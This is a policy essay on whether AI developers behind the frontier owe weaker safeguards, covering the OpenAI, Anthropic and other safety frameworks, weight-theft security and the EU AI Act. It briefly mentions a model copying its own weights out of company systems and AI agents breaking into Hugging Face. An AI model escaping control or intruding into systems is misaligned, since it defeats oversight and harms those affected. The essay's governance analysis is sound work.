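A duty tied strictly to the frontier could leave a much longer gap than any in the table. Leader will probably have a better model by month 5. If Follower owes full safeguards only once it matches Leader's best model, and stays five months behind, its duty never begins, even though its own model has been dangerous since month 5.

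Holding back the release protects hospitals from Follower's customers but not from thieves. The weights exist from month 5 whether or not Follower sells access, and a thief can run the model without Follower's screening. Follower therefore has to have security for the weights ready by the end of training, and probably sooner, since a partly trained model may also be worth stealing.

The gap is also much worse if Follower publishes its weights, because it then never ends. With a closed model, the gap lasts four months and ends when the safeguards go live in month 9.

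### How long real safeguards take

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is meant to stop people from using a model to help make weapons of mass destruction and to stop criminals from stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need this standard but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if the company had not yet established that the model needed them.

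The two launches were about three months apart, but work on the new safeguards took longer. Some of the researchers who attacked them for Anthropic in 2025 had joined an earlier round of testing in 2024. Anthropic doesn't give a total in months, so the timeline's figure of nine months could be too high or too low.

Some protections are quick to change. Anthropic trains the classifiers that screen conversations on artificial examples of permitted and prohibited requests. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the company uses a model to write many variations of it, trains a classifier on them, and aims to deploy the defence within days to weeks. A follower could probably build its first classifiers faster than Anthropic did, because Anthropic has published the method. It would still have to install them wherever customers use its model, including on other companies' platforms.

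Protecting the weights takes longer. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which works because the files are large. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take two weeks, long enough that somebody might notice. Anthropic still described these limits as preliminary when it launched Opus 4.

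Security also requires staff. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security and related jobs, just inside the 5–10% range anticipated in its standard. At a start-up with forty employees, the same share would be about two people.

ASL-3 doesn't cover attacks by a foreign government that specifically targets the company, or by a sophisticated insider. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and judged that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. According to SecurityWeek, the study suggests that the strongest protections could take five years to put in place. A year after the RAND study, Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, still thought the United States was years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states.

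Much of that time goes on steps that a company can't hurry. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, focuses on measures with long lead times, such as constructing secure buildings and buying hardware. Some of the proposed security features for AI chips take years to develop, so a company has to approach chipmakers while they are still designing the chips.

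With a lag of five months, these building times give very different starting dates. If classifiers take three months, Follower can start building them in month 2, after Leader has crossed the dangerous level. Security improvements that take a year must start in month −7, and those that take five years in month −55. A rule with one starting date for all safeguards would be too late for some or needlessly early for others.

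A follower may be able to protect hospitals without the security measures that take longest to put in place. An amateur is unlikely to steal the model from a data centre, and a government that stole it would have little reason to share it with amateurs. A criminal gang might steal it and sell access, so the improvements that take a year matter more against gangs. A follower may also have more security work left to do than a leader. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were only finishing RAND's second security level or reaching its third.

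### What hospitals can do with five months

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a frontier model's arrival and the spread of its equivalents an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) describes it as a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She thinks that trying to permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading would be invasive and ineffective, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. But she wants to delay its spread long enough to strengthen society's defences.

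Bernardi and colleagues sort such preparations by where they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes an attack harder or less attractive to attempt, for example through a credible threat of prosecution. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in hospital software. Remedies limit the damage from a successful attack, as backup power does when a hospital loses its electricity. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model so that others have time to prepare, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

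How much a delay achieves depends on when the hospitals start repairing their defences. In another illustrative case, attackers with an unguarded model break into one hospital a month. Repairs take 20 months, and the rate of break-ins falls steadily to zero over that time. Leader's own safeguards work perfectly.

| When attackers get an unguarded model | When hospitals start repairs | Total break-ins |
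|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 0 | 10 |
| Month 5 | Month 5, when attacks begin | 10 |
| Month 5 | Month 0, when Leader reports the danger | 5.6 |
| Month 5 | Month −6, after an accurate forecast | 2.0 |

If hospitals wait for attacks before acting, the sceptics are largely right, because Leader's safeguards postpone the same ten break-ins by five months. If the hospitals start when Leader reports what its model can do, the five-month delay prevents nearly half of the harm, and starting six months earlier, on a forecast, prevents most of the rest. Toner recommends lengthening the buffer in both ways, by delaying the spread of a capability and by predicting it sooner. In this example, the forecast that warns the hospitals in month −6 would also give Follower time to start its safeguards in month −4.

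The 20 months may be optimistic. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. If hospitals needed ten years, starting in month 0, the five-month delay would still prevent about five break-ins, but out of a total of 60. Short delays help most when defenders can act quickly, as with a software update, and much less when a hospital has to replace old equipment.

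The buffer ends as soon as any developer behind the frontier releases an unguarded model. If Follower protects its model properly but Publisher releases an unguarded one in month 7, Follower has extended the buffer from five months to seven and prevented about 1.4 more break-ins. If Publisher doesn't release its model until month 12, Follower's safeguards prevent four. Follower can't know which will happen.

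With many followers, at least one is likely to be careless. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of protecting their models well, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Bernardi and colleagues expect some developers to leave out safeguards because these can make a product worse. They cite the French company Mistral, which released some weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. The possibility of another careless developer lowers the expected value of Follower's safeguards but doesn't reduce it to zero, because Follower may be the first to arrive.

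Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not work if AI progress is very fast, because society may then face several new kinds of attack at once, along with economic and political upheaval. She is also much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### If Follower never catches up

Starting work in month −4 requires a forecast, and such forecasts are unreliable because lags vary too much from one advance to the next. A follower may spend nine months preparing for a dangerous model, then run out of money or switch to making translation software before it trains one, in which case the safeguards would protect nobody.

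It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it launched the model, and it found that such judgements take longer as models approach a threshold. So Follower could wait a long time for proof that Leader's model had crossed it.

For misuse by customers, a regulator doesn't need to make the forecast, because it can forbid the release of any model above the dangerous level until the safeguards are ready. Follower then has a strong reason to make its own forecast, since starting late would keep a finished product off the market. The rule requires nothing of a company that never reaches the level. Acting early also helped Anthropic, which could develop, test and refine its protections before it needed them, and could remove them later if Opus 4 turned out to be less dangerous than it feared.

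This rule is not enough to protect the weights, because a thief can steal them before the release. Somebody therefore has to act on a forecast of when Follower will arrive. If Follower arrives three months sooner than expected, its weights are exposed for that time. If it arrives three months later, it has only paid for its security too early.

Developers waste less on unnecessary preparation if they divide the work into stages. A task force that includes Thiergart and colleagues wants AI companies to be able to activate the highest level of security within six months of deciding to, which requires doing the slowest work in advance. Nevo also recommends developing the tools early without necessarily using them all at once, and argues that having this option doesn't by itself slow AI development.

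Suppose the first stage of Follower's security takes six months and costs $2 million, the second takes three months and costs $8 million, and Follower has a 30% chance of reaching the dangerous level. Doing both stages early costs $10 million. Doing the first stage early, and the second only if Follower is on course to reach that level, costs $4.4 million on average, and a follower that never catches up loses $2 million. Follower still has to begin the first stage in month −4, based on a forecast. But the second stage can wait until month 2, when Leader's model already exists and Follower may be able to test a partly trained version of its own.

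Regulators could use similar evidence to decide whose duties should begin. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that reports of computing use and registration of large training runs can show in advance where new capabilities are most likely to appear. Regulators could usually leave a developer alone if it has no large run planned, though it might still catch up by modifying another developer's open-weight model.

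A follower also needn't pay for all the preparation. Nevo wants the US government to fund much of the research and to build small, highly secure data centres, partly as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical only after training. A follower with such a model could move the weights there, if it had kept them safe until then.

Bernardi and colleagues raise another objection to duties that begin at a fixed level of capability. As training gets cheaper, those duties would apply to ever smaller developers and might one day apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They suggest that measures based on relative performance may remain more feasible, provided that society also adapts. Their objection is a good reason not to police every student who can train an old but dangerous model in ten years, when plenty of unguarded copies will probably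 be available. It is a much weaker reason to excuse Follower in month 5, when only one other model, Leader's, can do the same thing and hospitals have barely begun their repairs.

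## How developers' own policies treat rivals' safeguards

Some developers have published the conditions under which a competitor's weak safeguards would let them weaken their own. These conditions appear in their safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they test for severe risks and what safeguards they will use. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

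Some companies compare their model with others when deciding whether it is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. Others consider competitors only when deciding how strong the safeguards should be. A developer behind the frontier would do better under the first kind of policy, because a model that never counts as dangerous needs no exception from the strong safeguards.

### Lowering a safeguard because of a rival

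OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for skills in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The leader's model did not exist in 2021, so a follower with this policy could not cite that model to show that its own is below the High level.

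Competitors matter when OpenAI sets its safeguards. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself for that capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it accepts further conditions:

- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
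- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to validate this.

A company can weaken its safeguards a great deal and still be more protective than a rival. If the rival's model has a capability of 8 and safeguards that are 50% effective, attackers get 4 from it. A company with an equally capable model and 95% effective safeguards could cut them to 51% and still be more protective, although attackers would then get 3.92 from its model instead of 0.4. If the rival has published its weights and somebody has removed the refusals, almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The limit on how far a company can weaken its safeguards therefore has to come mostly from the condition about overall risk.

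The clause also covers a rival that has developed a dangerous model but not released it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a short public summary, mentions only rivals that release such a model. The difference matters because attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it.

A less conspicuous passage could matter more than the rival clause. Whenever OpenAI reviews a model at one of these levels, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the risk that already exists because of other companies' models and the safeguards on them. Read literally, this lets the panel accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, without the announcement that the rival clause requires.

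After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. It does not appear to have published a new version by late November. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, it linked to the April 2025 version, where it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. None of the nine posts listed on the OpenAI *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November announced a new framework.

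OpenAI's practice has changed more than its written policy. The company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. The new monitoring of training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. These changes leave the rival clause as it was, but they increase what a company could save by invoking such a clause.

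OpenAI has also written a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Under this policy, OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, so it presumably can't use the rival clause to lower its safeguards past that point.

Google DeepMind's clause is narrower because it concerns the security of weights. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, quoted by Williams and colleagues, the company may adjust its recommended security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". The February 2025 version went further, since the company's adoption of its protocols as a whole could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework again in April 2026, adding a new kind of capability level in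 certain domains.

Strong security can still be useful when a rival's is weaker. If thieves have a 20% chance each year of stealing Leader's weights and an independent 5% chance of stealing Follower's, the chance that they steal at least one set is 24%. If Follower relaxes its security to match Leader's, that rises to 36%. Follower's security stops mattering only when thieves can already get an equally capable model, for example because someone has published its weights.

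### Deciding that a model isn't dangerous

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take other models into account at an earlier stage. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

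Taken literally, Meta's test gives a sensible answer when the only alternative is well guarded. If a wave of hospital break-ins counted as a catastrophe and attackers could get almost nothing from Leader, Follower's unguarded model would be critical, because the break-ins would not occur without it. The test fails when Follower and Publisher both offer the capability without safeguards. Removing either model alone would not prevent the break-ins, so neither is critical, and the same test would clear each of Parfit's two shooters.

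In its framework, also from February 2025, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information people already have, including open-weight models. That is a better baseline than the best closed models, which may be well guarded. In its framework from the same month, Amazon assesses whether a model gives material help beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search. Williams and colleagues think that "existing tools" might include other models.

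Both tests can reclassify a model that hasn't changed. For example, a company might treat a gain of at least two points over the best open-weight model as material. Its policy would then class a model with a capability of 8 as dangerous while the best open-weight model has a capability of 5, but not after somebody publishes one with a capability of 7. Attackers who switched from that open-weight model to an unguarded version of the company's model would still gain a point.

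| Developer and version | What another company's model can change | When it can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires for a dangerous capability | A rival lacks comparable safeguards, and OpenAI meets the further conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended security for weights | Similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | The catastrophe could occur without Meta's model |
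| Microsoft, February 2025 | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | The model adds little to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model crosses a danger threshold | The model adds no material help beyond public research or existing tools |

### Anthropic's three approaches

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and has since changed its treatment of competitors twice. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with government authorities. Such an emergency might arise, for example, if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

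Anthropic broadened this exception considerably in October 2024. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would add only a small amount of risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The clause didn't require the other developer to have released anything, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast.

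Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4 of July, has taken its present approach since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. It presents the change as the answer to a collective action problem. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. But if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, Anthropic argues, the careless ones set the pace of development and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

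Anthropic's plans for its own models can differ greatly from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it plans to use protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards. For the industry, it recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with these weapons. This would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights.

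The industry-wide recommendations essentially tie a developer's duties to fixed thresholds for what its models can do. They don't mention weaker duties for developers that reach a threshold later than others. However, Anthropic wants whoever enforces the recommendations to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

Competitors now have less influence over Anthropic's existing safeguards than they did under the 2024 clause. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want chemical or biological weapons. Before 2026, a careless rival could have been a reason to lower them. The promise can change whenever the policy does, though, and Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The promise also doesn't help in the hospital case, because none of the policy's four danger thresholds covers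 breaking into computers.

Anthropic can still use the marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead when AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. It then has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It publishes these explanations in a Risk Report every three to six months.

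If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the report needs approval from the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic doesn't define "major", so an argument could matter enough to need publishing but not enough to need the extra approval.

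### Why a clear leader owes more

Appendix A of the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
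| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

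Anthropic's table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that situation, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. It therefore accepts stricter duties as a clear leader than in a close race.

Delaying a release achieves more when no competitor is close. While a clear leader holds back its model, nobody else has the capability, but in a close race a careless competitor may release an equivalent model the next week. A clear leader can also wait, at least for a while, without losing its position.

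That delay may be short. Anthropic doesn't say how large a lead must be to count as significant. If it had a five-month lead and considered a lead under two months insignificant, it would delay for at most three months. It could retrain its classifiers in that time, but probably not build defences against theft by states. Since followers have recently matched leaders in three to eight months on most measures, Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

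Appendix A can also constrain a company that is behind. If Anthropic trailed a single careful leader and nobody else was near, it would have to match that leader's safeguards and delay until it did. That would be the right result for Follower in June, when the only comparable model is well guarded. But one careless developer is enough to remove this duty. If each of three competitors independently has a 70% chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk, the chance that all three can is only 34%.

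Anthropic's case for continuing in a close race is that the world would be worse if only careless companies built the most advanced AI than if Anthropic built it too. This also differs from Follower's excuse that attackers can get the same help elsewhere, because it could be true even if Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a lot of harm. But it could be true only if Anthropic stays substantially more careful than the others while keeping up with them.

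In the earlier example of a race, where the first powerful system decides the outcome, a third developer with a 50% chance of making its own system safe lowered the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76%. If the pressure to keep up reduced that 50% to below about 19%, the third developer would do less harm by dropping out. These figures are invented, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in believing that it is well above the real threshold.

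### The dispute over version 3

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report how Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the new version, defends it. Karnofsky stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and says that RAND's fifth level of security isn't currently possible. He also considers sufficient regulation unlikely. If he is right, Anthropic would have had to either pause for a long time or break a unilateral promise to meet the highest standards.

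Another reason Anthropic changed its policy was that, under the old one, admitting a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it. This is a fair objection to any fixed-threshold duty when developers grade their own models. But a rule based on competitors gives developers a similar incentive to exaggerate how dangerous and badly guarded their competitors' models are.

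Williams and Freund, both of GovAI, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They see three options Anthropic had if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. It could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the 2024 clause to escape it, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks, as it did. They prefer the last option because they think a company should be honest about promises it won't keep.

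They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends deployment will not get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. And if the problem requires collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

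The most important change may be in what Anthropic does when it lacks information about its competitors. Under the 2024 clause, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors didn't have similar safeguards. Now it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger protections if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether either condition is met, and in those cases the strong safeguards no longer apply by default. OpenAI's clause still keeps them by default, at least on paper, because OpenAI has to confirm a rival's failure before it relaxes anything.

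Board approval only partly makes up for this. Directors and trustees can reject a bad argument and may be more willing to do so than the executives who made it. But Anthropic sets its own goals, measures its own progress and usually chooses what to remove from the public reports. It has to commission an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers would need to judge the report, or when the Trust asks for one. Williams and Freund suggest some improvements that would take little effort, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals and a Board vote before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level.

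### Checking a rival before relaxing

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to use a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to lower its own must establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The frameworks they examined don't explain how a company would establish any of this.

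A company can mistake a rival's harmless model for a dangerous one. Anthropic had trouble judging how dangerous even its own Opus 4 was, and a rival's published results may come from different tests than the company's own. Companies sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but a developer that wants to relax its safeguards can't count on its rival's cooperation.

A developer assessing a rival's safeguards risks overlooking protections that exist, partly because two companies can reach the same result by different methods. If Follower blocks dangerous answers with a classifier and Leader removed the dangerous material from its training data, Follower may find no classifier on Leader's model and conclude that the model is unprotected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

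**The effect on total risk.** OpenAI's clause forbids a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's 2024 clause referred to a "small" one, but neither gives a number. The company also has to work out which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, before the total rises too far. Even if it gets the first two judgements right, attackers may not know of the rival's model, may not bother to switch, or may gain by using both. The argument hardly applies to accidents and loss of control. Yet OpenAI's clause makes no exception for AI self-improvement, the category under which its framework lists loss of control as a risk.

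Even fairly accurate checks of this kind can often flag the wrong models. Suppose a company examines a hundred rival models, ten of which are dangerous and badly guarded, and its examination gives the right answer 90% of the time. It will correctly flag nine of the ten and wrongly flag nine of the other ninety, so half of the models it cites as a reason to relax its own safeguards will have been flagged by mistake.

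Wrongly thinking a rival is unguarded does more harm than overlooking a rival that really is. The first mistake may make a company the easiest source of the capability, while the second wastes money on redundant safeguards. Companies naturally tend to think well of their own safeguards, which pushes them toward the first mistake.

### Has anyone used such a clause?

No developer is publicly known to have done so. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and through 2026 it mostly added safeguards. In November it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

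The lack of announcements is much weaker evidence about the other companies. If Microsoft's evaluators found that a new model added little to what people can already do with open-weight models, they would record a lower level of danger. Microsoft's policy wouldn't treat that as an exception, so outsiders wouldn't see one.

Williams and colleagues give some reasons why a company might hesitate to relax its safeguards openly. Customers could lose trust in it. If its model later helped to cause harm, the company could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, having removed precautions against it. Strong safeguards can also attract customers and staff and prepare a company for stricter laws. These incentives probably restrain a famous company more than an obscure one.

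Many trailing developers have no clause about rivals to invoke. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Mistral were not among the thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025. Among the thirteen, Williams and colleagues reported no comparison with competitors' models at xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42, Magic or Shanghai AI Lab. But Meta and Amazon, which both released models well behind the frontier in 2026, use tests that can rate a model as less dangerous if similar help already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have led more often, tend to judge danger against a fixed past date and consider competitors later. A trailing company would want the more lenient test, but the remaining six companies are too few to show that trailing causes a company to choose it.

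Developers behind the frontier can act differently from how they have promised to act. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in careful stages, although the framework it helped write requires less of trailing models. Mistral published some weights without safeguards. A trailing developer without a framework could do either, and its customers and regulators have no written commitment to hold it to before it releases the weights.

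## What the law asks of developers behind the frontier

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy but not a statute. Whether a statute is less strict for developers behind the frontier depends largely on what triggers its duties. Some triggers are fixed thresholds, such as a set amount of training computation, that stay the same whatever competitors build. Others depend on how a model compares with the best ones in existence. The European Union's AI Act has both kinds, while California and New York rely on fixed thresholds.

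### Two triggers in one European law

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The companies that put these models on the EU market, called providers, must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

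Article 51 sets the fixed trigger. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). That threshold was still in the text as of July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Article 3 sets the relative trigger by defining high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

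Suppose Follower used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with a capability of 8, which matched Leader's best model at the time. Leader then releases a model with a capability of 10. Follower's model will always be above the computing threshold, because its training compute can't change. But it no longer matches the most advanced models, so it may fall outside the definition in Article 3, even though it is just as useful as before to somebody attacking a hospital.

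The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the definition changes in this way. The Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

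To be exempt, Follower has to persuade the Commission. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so Follower's case is harder at three times the threshold than just above it. Follower's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but Follower must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

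A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time its provider notifies the Commission. The guidelines don't describe a similar route out of the strict regime for a model that was among the most advanced at notification and fell behind later. However, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A developer that was already behind when it notified the Commission may therefore find it easier to leave the strict regime than one that fell behind later.

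Good safeguards don't exempt a model from classification. The European Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and reducing. That is sensible for Follower's own model, because otherwise a company that had safeguards would no longer be required to maintain them. But the definition also doesn't take into account the safeguards on the models that set the frontier. Follower can therefore use Leader's new model to help argue that Follower's own model is no longer advanced, even if Leader's model is closed and so well guarded that it gives attackers almost no help.

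The Commission could correct this by using its power to designate models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data. The number of users also counts, so a widely used model could qualify even if it scores lower on tests than the most advanced models.

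### A fixed number that has to move

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments.

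If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, Follower's model would drop below it without becoming any safer. The Commission could still designate the model, but that would require a separate decision. If the Commission kept raising the threshold as the frontier advanced, it would work much like a threshold defined relative to the frontier.

Leaving the threshold alone causes a different problem, because the Act's presumption then catches fast followers more reliably than slow ones. Suppose Leader needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the dangerous level, and better methods cut the computation needed threefold each year. A follower five months behind would need about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would pass the threshold, but one two years behind would need only about 6.7 × 10²⁴ and would stay below it. If methods improved 20-fold a year, a follower little more than seven months behind could stay below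 it too. Missing the slow followers would be a good result if unguarded copies were already common when they arrived, but the threshold doesn't measure how common those copies are.

### Weights that are not worth stealing

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way for providers to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Two provisions in the code's safety and security chapter can help a developer behind the frontier.

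Commitment 6 normally requires a provider to protect its model's weights from theft, for example by encrypting them, limiting who has access and checking the backgrounds of staff. The protections must stop attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

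Suppose Follower's closed model has a capability of 8. It is exempt if people can already download a model with a capability of 9. A downloadable model with a capability of 8 isn't enough, because Follower's model has to be inferior to it. A closed model with a capability of 10 doesn't help either. So the exemption depends on what people can already download, not on distance from the frontier. Once a better model is available to download, that is very unlikely to change, because nobody can recall published weights.

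Samwald and colleagues don't explain whether the exemption applies when Follower's model is worse overall but better at one dangerous task. A thief would gain something by stealing such a model, so the safer reading is that a model must be inferior in every capability relevant to a systemic risk to be exempt. They ask readers to interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing such risks, which supports that reading.

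A second difficulty is that Commitment 6 covers isolating a model so that it can't copy its own weights out of the company's systems, as well as preventing theft. Stealing Follower's model is pointless if a rival model can be downloaded, but an escape by Follower's model would be just as harmful. Follower's other commitments still apply, including keeping the risk of losing control acceptable, and it may need the same isolation to meet them.

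### Models that resemble a safe one

The second provision covers "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. The reference model must either have undergone a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

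The provider has to establish three things about the new model:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no other known difference, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

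The provider must justify all this in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and leave a wide margin for uncertainty. In return, it gets some relief from outside scrutiny and paperwork:

| Ordinary duty | Relief for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
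| Update the report on the most capable models every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every systemic risk |
| Publish summaries of the safety framework and model report where necessary | Not required for a model that qualifies, or for the framework if all the provider's models qualify |

None of this permits weaker refusals or filters. If Follower removed a filter that the reference model has, its new model would probably no longer qualify. The provision resembles the European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. It rewards a company for matching a safe model, whereas clauses in some developers' own policies let them relax their safeguards in response to a dangerous one.

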